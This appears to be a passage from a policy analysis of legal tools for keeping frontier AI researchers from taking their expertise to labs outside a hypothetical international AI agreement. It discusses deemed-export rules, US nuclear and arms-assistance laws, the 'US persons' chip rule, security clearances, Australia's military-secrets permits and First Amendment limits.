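Deemed-export law governs what further technology may be shared with foreign nationals, but it does not control where they may go with what they already know. An excluded firm stops producing frontier methods on the day the ban begins, so it has little new to withhold from them.

BIS could list the lab's training methods, and the lab would have to stop discussing them with the Chinese visa holder. But the visa holder already knows them and is free to fly to Hangzhou. American technology stays under the regulations wherever it is, so explaining a listed method to a Chinese employer would still require a license. To enforce that, BIS would have to learn about a conversation in another country and then find a way to reach the person who spoke.

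The rule doesn't restrict what the American may learn, because she is a citizen, but explaining a listed method to foreign colleagues would be an export whether she did it in San Francisco or abroad. She could still take the foreign job and work there on anything except controlled American technology, unless a separate limit on citizens' services to foreign programs applied. The American regulations cover the Briton in London only for American technology that reaches the lab. They mostly don't apply to the Hangzhou researcher, who has worked with Chinese methods.

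A control would be more effective if it began well before a ban. Suppose BIS had listed training methods a year before the ban and the lab had kept its foreign staff away from every new one. If methods become three times as efficient each year, which is the usual estimate, those employees would start the ban knowing only techniques that need about three times as much computing as the current ones. But the lab would have had to keep a large share of its technical staff from doing the work it hired them for, and their colleagues would have had to avoid discussing the new methods with them for a year.

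There is little evidence that the rule stops people from sharing controlled technology in conversation. BIS does punish illegal exports. Miller & Chevalier lists a penalty of about $252 million for the equipment maker Applied Materials and one of $140 million, shared with the Justice Department, for the chip-design company Cadence. But the cases it highlights from 2025 and early 2026 concern machines, design tools and sensors that went to foreign customers. None involved what one employee told another. Conversations usually leave no record, unlike shipments, which produce invoices and customs papers. Just Security proposes that labs log everything employees type into internal models and everything the models produce. This would help when the controlled information comes from a model, but not when it comes from a colleague.

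The rule could also obstruct the joint project, since an international body would presumably employ people of many nationalities. If its methods included controlled American technology, its American staff might need a license for each foreign colleague they briefed. The US government would have to write an exception for the project and decide whether the exception covered employees from states that had not joined.

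### Different rules for different passports

The American and the visa holder do the same job equally well, and neither has done anything wrong. If BIS restricted the lab's methods, the American could keep working as before, but the visa holder would need a license, which might never be granted, and would miss meetings about those methods while waiting. The rule can also hurt people who never work with controlled technology, because an employer with two equally good applicants has a reason to choose the one who needs no paperwork.

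The June order was harsher than the ordinary rule because it did not distinguish between countries. Under its terms, a British engineer at Anthropic lost access just as a Chinese engineer did, though either could have kept it with a green card.

The security argument for unequal treatment is that a government has leverage over its own citizens that it lacks over other people, because it can threaten their relatives or offer them a career at home. China, for example, recruits researchers abroad through state programs such as Qiming. An employer can easily check someone's nationality, whereas finding out whether they are working for a foreign government takes an investigation and may be impossible. The history of nuclear weapons gives the argument some support, since a well-enforced rule of this kind would have made A. Q. Khan's Dutch employer ask for permission before letting him see centrifuge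 designs.

Citizenship is evidence about risk, but only weak evidence about any one person. Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, was never a Soviet citizen. Chinese programs have also targeted top researchers with no ties to China, according to Just Security, and a rule about Chinese citizens would miss them. It would also burden a very large number of innocent people. In a survey cited by Just Security, 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Not all of them are still Chinese citizens, but many must be.

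Unequal treatment might also cause some of the departures that a government wants to prevent. Just Security warns, without measuring the effect, that if American labs become unwilling to hire foreigners, talent will go elsewhere, and that China is the main alternative. Still, Michigan's inventors left for other states when the law became less favorable to them, and a researcher whose employer has barred them from their own project has a stronger reason to leave than those inventors had.

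Some export rules depend on a person's ties to other countries rather than on nationality alone. Under one Bureau of Industry and Security exception for companies abroad, nationality does not by itself bar an employee from receiving American technology. The company screens the employee for "substantive contacts" with countries under an arms embargo, such as regular travel, a home or a salary there.

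Japan extended its deemed export controls to some residents in May 2022. Before then, a foreigner who worked for a Japanese employer or had lived in the country for six months generally counted as a resident, and companies could share controlled technology with residents without a license. Companies now need a license to share it with a resident who is under contract to a foreign government or company, receives a large part of their income from a foreign government, or acts on a foreign government's instructions. The same test applies to residents of any nationality, including Japanese citizens.

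Rules of this kind are fairer, but they require employers to ask about people's finances and foreign connections, a form of personnel vetting that is also intrusive. They would also have to be rewritten for an agreement on AI. If China had joined, the United States would have less reason to keep frontier methods from Chinese citizens, though it might still fear a covert project there. Suspicion would shift to citizens of the states that had stayed out, many of whom may have emigrated because their own country had no frontier lab to work for.

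## Limits on citizens' technical help to foreign programs

Deemed-export rules would leave an American researcher free to take a job at a foreign lab, provided she kept controlled American technology out of the work. A government can close that gap by regulating the help itself. Such a law applies wherever the technology came from and wherever the help is given. It would cover an American engineer who advised a foreign bomb program while in Dubai, even if none of the technology he discussed came from the United States.

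Governments have laws like this for nuclear technology, weapons and some chipmaking, and MIRI's do-not-assist paragraph would require one for AI.

### Permission to advise a foreign reactor

The American rules on nuclear help (Part 810) come closest to what an AI agreement would need. Anyone subject to American jurisdiction needs the energy secretary's permission to take part, even indirectly, in producing plutonium or enriched uranium abroad. The Department of Energy applies the rules to most work on reactors and their fuel. Its definition of assistance includes "instruction, skills, training, working knowledge, consulting services", which covers tacit knowledge that a list of controlled documents would leave out.

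An American engineer may help with an ordinary power reactor without applying first if the country is on the department's approved list. For any other country, the engineer needs a specific authorization, which the secretary can grant only with the State Department's agreement and after consulting the Commerce and Defense departments and the nuclear regulator. Help with the most sensitive steps, such as enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used fuel, requires a specific authorization in every country.

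The rules on assisting foreign nuclear programs used to list the countries for which engineers needed permission. The Department of Energy (2015) replaced that list with one of countries for which they did not, so engineers now need permission for any country the department has not yet considered. *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* added the Philippines and Singapore to the approved list after the secretary cleared them in September 2025. An AI agreement could adapt this system by letting researchers work for the joint project without applying, but requiring permission for AI work in any state that had not joined.

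Prosecutors use Part 810 against people who give advice. In 2017 a judge sentenced Szuhsiung Ho, a naturalised American engineer, to two years in prison for recruiting American nuclear experts to help a Chinese state-owned power company without authorization. The work concerned civilian reactors, and Ho could have applied for permission.

Nuclear engineers know what the rules cover because the listed activities, such as enriching uranium and making heavy water, have changed little in decades. A list of frontier AI methods would need constant revision.

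The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) similarly restrict "defense services". Americans need State Department approval to help foreigners design, build, repair or use anything on the US Munitions List, whether in the United States or abroad, and training counts as help. John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, received a four-year prison sentence in 2009 after he let Chinese and Iranian graduate students work on an Air Force drone project. But the list covers military equipment and does not include general-purpose language models.

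The European Union controls technical assistance under Article 8 of its 2021 dual-use regulation, which covers civilian goods that also have military uses. The definition covers advice, training and passing on skills, including by telephone. A person needs a license only if the help relates to a listed item and the authorities have warned that the item may be meant for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Someone who already knows of such a use must report it and wait for a decision. Public information and basic scientific research are exempt.

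The EU rule applies to residents, whereas the American rules also apply to citizens abroad. Article 8 covers a Brazilian who lives in Paris but not a French engineer who settles in Dubai. A residence-based rule is fairer to citizens who left long ago, but it would do little against talent flight.

In October 2025, China's commerce ministry issued a rule forbidding Chinese citizens to give substantive help to foreign rare-earth mining and magnet-making without permission. The ministry suspended the rule a month later as part of a trade truce with the United States. A similar rule for AI, also based on citizenship, would apply to the Hangzhou researcher anywhere in the world.

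### Five days' notice for Americans in Chinese chipmaking

Section 744.6 of the export regulations, usually called the "US persons" rule, is the American rule with the best evidence of its effects. Without a license, Americans may not "support" foreign nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programs, or the military-intelligence services of China, Russia and several other countries. Under the current text in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, support includes any job or service that the person knows "may assist or benefit" one of these programs, even if no American technology is involved.

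The term "US person" covers citizens, permanent residents, refugees, American companies and anyone who is in the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023). A Chinese citizen working in San Francisco on a visa is therefore a US person only while in the country.

On 7 October 2022 BIS extended the rule to Chinese chipmaking, effective 12 October. It did not need a new statute because existing regulations let it inform Americans that a particular activity "could involve" support for weapons programs. BIS told all Americans at once that helping to supply or service factories making advanced chips in China was such an activity.

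Nobody published a full count of the people affected. Jeong reported in *What about US export controls...* that the Wall Street Journal found 43 Americans in senior posts, mostly as chief executives, vice presidents or similar, at 16 Chinese chip companies. Gordon (2022), in *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms*, cites a Nikkei Asia estimate that hundreds of executives and professionals might have to choose between their jobs and their citizenship.

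Companies reacted within days. Gordon reported that Naura, a Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, told its American employees to stop research work immediately, and that the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its staff in the United States to stop dealing with Chinese customers. Asia Times cited Taiwanese press reports that American engineers from the equipment makers KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron had begun leaving Chinese factories. YMTC, China's largest maker of memory chips, asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave, according to Reuters' *China's YMTC asks core U.S. employees to leave* (2022), though it was unclear how many would have to go.

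YMTC's best-known American, Simon Yang, had stepped down as chief executive shortly before the rule. The South China Morning Post reported at the time that he remained deputy chairman. At AMEC, another equipment maker, two American directors later left the board. Zhang reports in *Tech war* that one of them, Du Zhiyou, stayed on as deputy general manager and a core technical employee, while the other gave up all his positions. Tom's Hardware's *Two execs of China-based chipmaking tools producer resign to meet U.S. requirements* describes two further changes that reduced AMEC's core technical team from nine people to seven.

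AMEC's founder, Gerald Yin, kept his job and gave up his American passport. Yin was born in Beijing, worked in Silicon Valley for two decades at companies including Intel, and founded AMEC in 2004 with 15 engineers from there. The company listed him as an American in its 2022 annual report and as Chinese in its 2024 report, according to Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026). It is not known how many others made the same choice.

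Some people may have left jobs they could legally have kept. BIS explained in its guidance that the chip restrictions covered people who authorised shipments to advanced factories, delivered goods to them or serviced their equipment. They did not cover clerical work or development work not directly tied to supplying or servicing particular items. An American who designed manufacturing processes at YMTC but never ordered or repaired a machine might therefore have needed no license. The National Law Review complained that this would have been useful to know on 7 October and doubted that all the departures had been necessary. TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working* reported that the rule would affect fewer people than first feared.

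A vague rule can drive employees out of a company faster than a precise one, because few people will risk prison to test what it means. A government in a hurry might welcome that, but it harms people who lose lawful jobs, and the effect may fade once lawyers have read the guidance.

### Whether the companies slowed down

At first, YMTC seemed likely to suffer. The market-research firm TrendForce (2022) reported in November that American staff had been key to YMTC's technical advances and that their resignations might delay its next ones. The following month, the US government put YMTC on the Entity List, which cut it off from American suppliers. The company reportedly dismissed up to 10 percent of its workforce, according to Silicon UK's *Blacklisted China Chip Giant YMTC Cuts ‘Hundreds’ Of Staff*.

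By early 2026 YMTC had recovered. Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker YMTC Claims 13% of $46 Billion Global NAND Market* (2026) reports that the company's first-quarter revenue rose nearly 445 percent from a year earlier. Much of that growth came from a worldwide shortage of memory chips, which raised the whole market's revenue by about 250 percent, but YMTC also gained on its rivals, raising its market share from 8 to 13 percent.

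The equipment makers grew too. AMEC's revenue rose about 44 percent in the first half of 2025, according to Caixin, and Quartr's *NAURA Technology Group (002371) H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026) reports that Naura grew about 31 percent over the whole year. But American export controls also helped both companies, since Chinese factories that could no longer buy the best foreign machines had to buy more Chinese ones. CSIS's *China’s Semiconductor Industry Advances despite U.S. Export Controls*, by the consultant Paul Triolo, describes how the controls pushed the industry and the government to work together on domestic replacements.

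The Chinese companies might have grown faster if the Americans had stayed, and nobody can separate the effect of the departures from that of the equipment ban, which began the same week. Still, the evidence makes it hard to believe that the departures crippled the industry. China had many other chip engineers, a large home market and a government willing to pay for alternatives. A small non-member state with a new AI lab would have fewer people to replace those it lost, so the same rule might hurt it much more.

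### A conference talk in Pyongyang

Virgil Griffith, an American researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency network, went to prison largely for a talk he gave at a cryptocurrency conference in Pyongyang in April 2019. The State Department had refused him permission to go. According to court papers summarised by Willkie (2022), a law firm, North Korean officials had approved his topics in advance, including how to use cryptocurrency to launder money and evade sanctions. He advised more than 100 people at the conference, according to the South China Morning Post's *US cryptocurrency expert Virgil Griffith jailed 63 months*, and later tried to recruit other Americans to provide similar help.

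Griffith pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most American sanctions. In April 2022 Judge Kevin Castel sentenced him to 63 months in prison and a $100,000 fine. *United States Citizen Who Conspired To Assist North Korea In Evading Sanctions* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) describes his offence as conspiring to provide services, including "technical advice". Griffith said at his sentencing that he had "arrogantly and erroneously" thought he knew better than the authorities, his colleagues and his family, who had all tried to dissuade him (Van Voris, 2022). Griffith left prison in April 2025, after a judge shortened his sentence, and sought a pardon, according to CoinDesk's *Former Ethereum Developer Virgil Griffith Leaves Prison, Seeks Pardon* (2025).

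Griffith's lawyers had argued that the sanctions statute and the First Amendment protected his talk because it was general and based on public information. Castel refused to dismiss the case on those grounds in 2021. Because Griffith then pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether the talk alone was a crime.

The case is a limited precedent for AI because American sanctions forbid nearly all services to North Korea. Prosecutors did not have to show that blockchain technology was dangerous or that the advice worked. They could not have brought the same case if he had given the talk to officials in Singapore, where he lived.

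### Which rules would reach a foreign AI lab

Suppose the American in San Francisco moves to a non-member state and joins a civilian lab that trains frontier models, taking no files and sharing no trade secrets. Existing American rules on technical help would cover her new job only in certain circumstances.

| Existing rule | When it would cover her work |
|---|---|
| Part 810 | The lab is helping to produce nuclear material |
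| US persons rule, weapons and intelligence | She knows her work may help a weapons program or a listed country's military-intelligence service |
| US persons rule, chipmaking | She supplies or services equipment for certain chip factories |
| Defense services | She helps to develop or use something on the munitions list |
| Sanctions | The lab is in a country such as North Korea, or the government has sanctioned it by name |

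If the lab is an ordinary company in a country on good terms with the United States, none of these rules applies. A prosecutor could argue that the researcher knew a general-purpose model might help someone design a weapon. A court would probably want evidence of an actual weapons program, since cloud computing or a chemistry textbook might help in the same way.

In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed widening the US persons rule. Congress had given BIS the power in December 2022 to regulate Americans' help to foreign military, security and intelligence services. The proposal, *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), would have required US persons to get a license before supporting the armed forces, military production or intelligence agencies of China and other countries under an American arms embargo. It would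 have kept the usual exemptions for published work, university courses and fundamental research. A companion proposal dealt with foreign security services.

BIS had not adopted the change by August 2026. The eCFR version of the rule from that month still covers only weapons programs, military intelligence and chipmaking, and BIS had last amended it in January 2025. The wider version might have covered help to a lab that built models for its country's army, but not to a purely civilian lab, because the 2018 export-control act does not include frontier AI among the activities for which it authorises limits on Americans' help.

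BIS could try the method it used in 2022 and inform Americans that frontier training "could involve" support for weapons programs. That would take days, and the 2018 act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual court review of government agencies. But the claim would be awkward, since the reason for the ban would be the danger of the AI itself. The president could instead declare an emergency and sanction a foreign lab by name, which would make working there a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. This would suit a few known labs, but it could not stop researchers from helping a lab the government had not yet discovered. If Congress added frontier development to the activities in the 2018 act, the ban would cover unknown labs too.

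### A phone call, a lecture, some code and a course

A statute would have to define help. For example, it could forbid citizens and residents from knowingly giving anyone outside the joint project "advice, training or other technical help with frontier development", with an exception for sharing published information.

A former colleague now at a foreign lab phones the American. His training run keeps failing, and after ten minutes she tells him which setting to change. The draft clearly covers this call because she knows who he is and what he is doing, and her advice is specific to his problem. However, the government would probably never learn of it. If he had falsely told her he was training a medical model, she would probably be innocent, since she would not know she was helping with frontier development.

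If she explains the same fix in a public lecture in London, she may help twenty labs instead of one, yet the exception for published information seems to protect her, as it would under the export regulations. A legislature could limit the exception to facts that were public before the lecture. Only the first speaker would then commit a crime, because anyone who repeated the point would be sharing public information. Griffith also spoke at a conference, but he was helping a particular government that had approved his topics, whereas the London lecture isn't meant for any particular beneficiary.

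Code is harder to classify. Suppose a researcher contributes a faster training method to an open software library that thousands of companies use, mostly for permitted work, and she knows that a foreign frontier lab uses it too. Under the "may assist or benefit" test in the US persons rule, she and nearly everyone who maintains AI software would be guilty. Under the draft, she has arguably not helped any particular person. A technical body could separately restrict code that is useful only for very large runs, such as software that synchronizes 50,000 chips, but much of what speeds up a large run also speeds up a small one.

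A university course on machine learning, open to enrolled students and based on textbooks, should stay legal even if some graduates later join a foreign lab. Otherwise the rule would shut down a good part of computer science teaching. A researcher who teaches a private two-week course to a foreign lab's new engineers might use only published papers and claim the exception, but the lab would be paying for her judgment about which papers matter. Part 810 would treat the course as assistance, because its definition includes training and working knowledge. The draft should therefore protect publishing but not tailored help that draws on published work.

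With that change, the draft would forbid the phone call and the private course but allow the lecture, the ordinary university course and most open code. It would be fairly clear and would not restrict most scientists. Like the export regulations, though, it would let a determined researcher post her advice publicly online.

### Whether technical advice is protected speech

The First Amendment argument against such laws begins with the premise that code and technical advice are speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export license. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that his source code was protected expression because programmers use source code to communicate ideas. The court soon withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules and the rehearing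 never produced a decision, so other courts may find *Bernstein* persuasive but are not bound by it.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) gives the premise firmer support. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. Another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is a means of exchanging ideas about programming. The government argued that code also makes a machine do something, and the court accepted that this matters. It suggested that officials could regulate what code does if they served an important interest and did not restrict speech much more than necessary. Advice given in English does not directly operate a machine, so the government would find this argument harder to use against the phone call.

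The next premise is that a ban on advice about frontier training regulates speech by its content, and so needs an unusually good justification. Under the ban, a researcher could advise a foreign lab on how to diagnose cancer but not on how to train a better general-purpose model. The government might answer that it is regulating the service, as it regulates unlicensed medical practice, and that any effect on speech is incidental.

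The Supreme Court largely rejected that answer in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). American activists wanted to teach the PKK, a Kurdish group that the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. A federal statute forbids giving such groups training or expert advice. The Court held that the law regulated the activists' speech by content, because it allowed them to talk to the PKK but not to pass on a "specific skill" or advice from "specialized knowledge". It still upheld the law, by six votes to three.

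The activists had also argued that their help was harmless, but the majority deferred to the government's judgment that even peaceful training could free a group's resources for violence and lend it legitimacy. That reasoning would greatly help a government defend a do-not-assist law, because it could argue that any help with a lab's easier problems frees its best people for frontier work. But the Court stressed that the statute covered only help given to, or coordinated with, listed foreign terrorist groups. Anyone could still praise the PKK independently. A foreign AI company doing work that is legal in its own country is a much less obvious enemy, so a judge might want stronger evidence that it is dangerous.

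Licensing raises a separate issue because courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which requires people to get official approval before speaking. The *Bernstein* panel objected that the encryption rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and provided no proper court review. The government can partly meet this objection by adding clear criteria, short deadlines and appeals, or by replacing the license with a criminal ban enforced after the speech. Part 810 and the US persons rule both depend on licenses, so copying them for AI would invite a prior restraint challenge.

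The cases suggest that the United States could probably forbid tailored help to foreign labs on a public list, particularly if Congress had found those labs dangerous. A general ban on publishing AI research would be far more vulnerable to legal challenge. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case six months later after similar information appeared elsewhere. A judge would probably consider few AI papers as dangerous as that article.

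British courts would judge a similar law under the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows proportionate limits on expression for national security. A Briton in London might therefore have less protection than an American.

### People who stay abroad or change passports

A researcher who stays in a non-member state is unlikely to face extradition. Countries generally extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both countries, and a state that welcomes frontier development is unlikely to make it a crime. The researcher's home government can still freeze their property and wait for them to leave the non-member state.

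The case of the chess player Bobby Fischer shows how long the wait can be. In 1992 he played a match in Yugoslavia for several million dollars after the US Treasury had warned him that this would violate sanctions. Prosecutors charged him that December, and he never went back to the United States. Japan detained him in 2004 when he tried to leave on a revoked American passport. He spent about eight months in custody until Iceland gave him citizenship, and he lived there for the rest of his life. Griffith lived in Singapore, but the FBI arrested him when he flew to Los Angeles in November 2019.

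An AI agreement would make staying abroad harder for a researcher who joined a lab in a non-member state. If every member state created the same crime, the researcher would risk arrest and extradition in all of them, and so might be unable to visit family or attend conferences in most rich countries. That might deter someone with children at school in California, but it would do less to deter someone whose family already lived in the non-member state, or who expected the agreement to collapse in a few years.

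A law based on nationality also gives people a reason to change nationality. An American who renounces citizenship and lives abroad is no longer a US person, though prosecutors can still charge them for what they did before. Gerald Yin's change of nationality lets him run AMEC without an American license for his own work. Most people would need another citizenship first to avoid becoming stateless, but a country that wanted frontier researchers could offer them citizenship on arrival.

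A legislature could close this escape by basing the restriction on a person's past work. Anyone who had done frontier development at an American lab after a certain date would remain bound, regardless of their later citizenship. This would also cover the Chinese visa holder after they returned to China, which the US persons rule does not. But under international law, states have much weaker authority over foreigners abroad than over their own citizens, and China would be unlikely to extradite one of its citizens for taking a job in Hangzhou. The claim of authority over a researcher would be easier to defend if they had accepted the restriction in exchange for access to the work.

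## Security clearances and permission to work abroad afterwards

A security clearance is a government's finding that someone may see classified information, and people who want one accept scrutiny and restrictions in exchange. Applicants answer questions about relatives, debts, drug use and foreign friends, and investigators check the answers. An American who passes signs a non-disclosure agreement that lasts for life unless the government releases them from it in writing. Intelligence officers also generally agree to let officials read anything they write about their work before it is published, which is called prepublication review.

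For a government worried about talent flight, a secrecy agreement has an advantage over trade-secret law because the government can enforce it even if the former employer has lost interest. But the agreement only forbids disclosure, so a former clearance holder can take a job abroad unless another law prevents it.

The information also has to be classified. Under the executive order on classification, American officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. A training method that a private lab developed with its own money normally doesn't qualify. Giving the lab's staff security clearances would not change that, so they would still have no classified methods to keep secret.

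### What clearance holders give up

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the common American rules on what clearance holders must report. The rules date from December 2016, according to ODNI's briefing on them, *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*. They took effect the following June, when the Defense Logistics Agency told its staff to report all unofficial foreign travel and foreign contacts. Agency heads can also refuse permission for a private trip, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. Someone who goes anyway risks losing the clearance, and probably the job, but the trip itself is not a crime. Some other countries go further and refuse to let people who hold secrets emigrate.

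*SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that oversees contractors' security, counts more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 company sites. A travel register for the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies would be far smaller. But cleared employees must report travel only while they have access to classified information or hold a sensitive post, and a government worried about talent flight would most want to know their travel plans when they leave.

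The promise to submit writing for review outlasts the job, and the government can enforce it without proving that a secret got out. In 1977 Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had served in Saigon, published a book about the chaotic American evacuation of the city. He had promised to get the agency's approval first but did not. The government accepted, for the purposes of its lawsuit, that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court still made him hand over everything he earned from the book, because he had broken his agreement and abused a position of trust. The Court ruled without hearing oral argument, and three justices dissented.

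A joint project could ask its own researchers for the same promise. A breach would be easy to prove if they published openly, but much harder if they explained a method privately to a foreign lab. Also, the remedy in Snepp's case was only money, and a foreign lab could reimburse a researcher for that.

Nobody has a right to a security clearance, and a person who is refused one has little recourse. Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State after the Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and a past drinking problem. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the Navy's reasons. The board could check only whether the Navy had followed its own procedures. Courts may still hear some constitutional claims, such as religious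 discrimination.

Egan could look for work elsewhere, but a frontier AI researcher might not be able to. If the joint project were the only lawful employer for frontier research and required a clearance, a refusal would end a researcher's career in the field, and no outside body could review whether the reasons were sound. Officials have abused this kind of power before. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos during the war and later opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the energy secretary annulled that decision, citing a flawed process.

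### Former intelligence staff in Abu Dhabi

In 2019 Reuters revealed that more than a dozen former American intelligence employees had worked in Abu Dhabi on Project Raven, a hacking operation for the United Arab Emirates. They helped the country spy on rival governments, journalists and human-rights activists, and some of the targets were Americans. The recruits were valuable because American agencies had taught them how to run such operations.

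Three of the hackers who moved from an American contractor to an Emirati one and carried on with the same work agreed in 2021 to pay about $1.7 million to avoid prosecution under hacking and arms-export laws. The export charge was possible because their hacking counted as a defense service, and they had no license to provide one. They reached the agreement more than five years after the move.

At the time of Project Raven, the law on former intelligence staff only required them to report foreign government jobs for two years after they left, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs*. Congress rewrote it twice in 2022. Under section 3073a of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, people who have held the most sensitive intelligence posts may not do security-related work for any foreign government for 30 months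 afterwards. For China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria, the ban is permanent. It covers advice as well as employment, and extends to companies that a foreign government controls or largely finances. An agency head can waive the ban for up to five years at a time, but time under a waiver doesn't count toward the 30 months.

People who take such work after the 30 months must still report it every year, and the statute sets no end date for that duty. Anyone who breaks the ban or deliberately fails to report can be imprisoned for up to five years.

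The official reason for the rules, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *ODNI issues IC Directive 712*, is that foreign governments might otherwise gain "the experience and expertise" of former employees. This concern goes beyond protecting particular secrets and is very close to the worry about AI researchers.

Whether 30 months would be long enough for AI depends on how fast the new employer's own program improves. Under the earlier assumptions of a one-year lead and threefold yearly gains, a researcher's methods would save almost no computing after 30 months if the program had become 1.5 times as efficient each year. They would still cut the computing needs of a nearly stagnant program by a factor of about 2.4.

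There is little public evidence on whether the ban works. The director of national intelligence must tell Congress each year how many former staff hold foreign jobs of this kind and who employs them, but that count leaves out people who turned such jobs down. No prosecution under the 2022 ban appears to have been made public.

### Australia's permits

Australia's law covers far more people and grew out of a scandal over fighter pilots. In October 2022 Britain's defence ministry warned that up to 30 former British military pilots had gone to train China's air force, reportedly for around £240,000 a year. They had know-how that is hard to write down, such as how Western crews fly and fight.

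According to *Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets (SAMS)* (2026), slides from the Australian regulator Defence Export Controls, the law responds partly to a former US fighter pilot who moved to Australia and trained Chinese military pilots through an academy in South Africa. The description fits Daniel Duggan, a former Marine whom Australian police arrested in 2022 at the request of the United States. He denies the American charges.

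Australia's *Defence Amendment (Safeguarding Australia’s Military Secrets) Act 2024* requires many former defence staff, civilian as well as military, to get a permit before they do any work for a foreign military or government body. State-controlled companies count as government bodies. The restriction lasts one, five or ten years, depending on the person's former job. Work for Britain, Canada, New Zealand or the United States needs no permit. All other Australian citizens and permanent residents need a permit only to train a foreign military or government body in military tactics or in technology from the military part of Australia's export-control list. Working or providing training without a required permit carries up to 20 years in prison.

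The minister must refuse a permit if they reasonably believe the work would harm Australia's security, defence or international relations. Applicants pay nothing and wait about 60 days, and a permit lasts at most three years. Before refusing a permit, the minister must normally give reasons and allow the applicant at least 14 days to reply. A refused applicant can appeal to a tribunal. This process is much fairer than Egan's treatment, though the minister can withhold reasons on security grounds.

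The only count of applications that seems to be public dates from the scheme's first month. Peter West, the defence department's chief security officer, said the department had received 291 and expected many more, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2024), which opposes the law. That September, West (2024) called the burden proportionate to the risk in *Safeguarding Australia’s Military Secrets legislation*, but gave no figures. The department does not appear to have published how many permits it has refused, so outsiders can't tell whether the scheme stops people or mostly records them.

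According to WorkSec (2026), a company that sells personnel-security services, police brought the first charges under the law in April 2026, against an Army reservist in South Australia who allegedly worked for a foreign military without a permit. Prosecutors took nearly two years to bring this first case, although the law carries severe penalties.

A government could adapt the scheme for AI fairly easily. It could list the jobs that count as frontier development, set a period for each, and exempt work for the joint project. Australia's ten-year limit is close to the roughly eleven years that a threefold advantage might last during a halt. But neither the Australian nor the American law would stop a researcher from joining a private AI lab abroad that received no government money and did no security work. An AI version would have to cover private employers, which would give officials a say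 in a much larger part of the job market.

The wider Australian rule also shows that a permit scheme can extend to people who have never worked in defence or held a clearance. Defence Export Controls gives the example of one such person, Sarah, a professor of encryption. A French university invites her to lecture and give training on hostile military encryption techniques, using only unclassified material. Sarah could well need a permit, because France is not one of the exempt countries and a state university might count as a government body.

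### People who never made the bargain

Most researchers at an excluded firm have never held a clearance, so they never made a promise in return for access to state secrets. They took jobs at private companies, and many published their work. If a legislature restricted where they could work after their firm had to stop frontier development, it would impose a duty on them and give them nothing in return.

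Australia's law already restricts former defence staff who left before it took effect, as well as those who left after, so a naval officer who resigned in 2020 has needed a permit for some foreign jobs since 2024. The officer had at least chosen secret work and could have expected some lasting obligations. The United States was more careful and limited its permanent ban to people who were still in a sensitive post after the new rules came in. Agencies had to let anyone who did not want to accept the ban move to another post within 30 to 60 days of being told about it.

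The American constitution forbids Congress to punish people for acts that were legal when they did them. This would probably not prevent a law that restricts new jobs based on past employment, because the crime would be taking the new job rather than having held the old one. But the government could not use its best argument from *Snepp*, where the Supreme Court said in a footnote that the CIA could have placed reasonable limits on its employees' speech even without a signed agreement. Researchers at an excluded firm were never government employees, so a court would have to treat the law as an ordinary restriction on speech and work.

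Governments should ask researchers to consent to these restrictions before a ban, while frontier jobs are still attractive. They could make a clearance, or a similar agreement, a condition of doing frontier research. Anyone who objected could leave, though they would keep the knowledge they already had. Consent would mean less if every lab demanded the same terms, but researchers would at least know the terms before they learned anything more.

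### Information that is secret from the moment it exists

American nuclear secrecy law binds even people who never agreed to it. The Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946, makes a category called Restricted Data secret by default, which includes the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel. Information stays in the category until the government removes it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The government reads the law as covering even a physicist who works out a bomb design at home, without a clearance or any government documents.

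The government relied on this reading in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb. Its writer, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government argued that the article was Restricted Data anyway. Judge Robert Warren doubted that it would let anyone build a bomb at home, but thought it might help a country develop one faster. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would damage free speech, whereas wrongly ruling against the government could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

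Warren barred publication, but the government later dropped the case, so no appeals court decided whether Congress can make a private person's own ideas secret.

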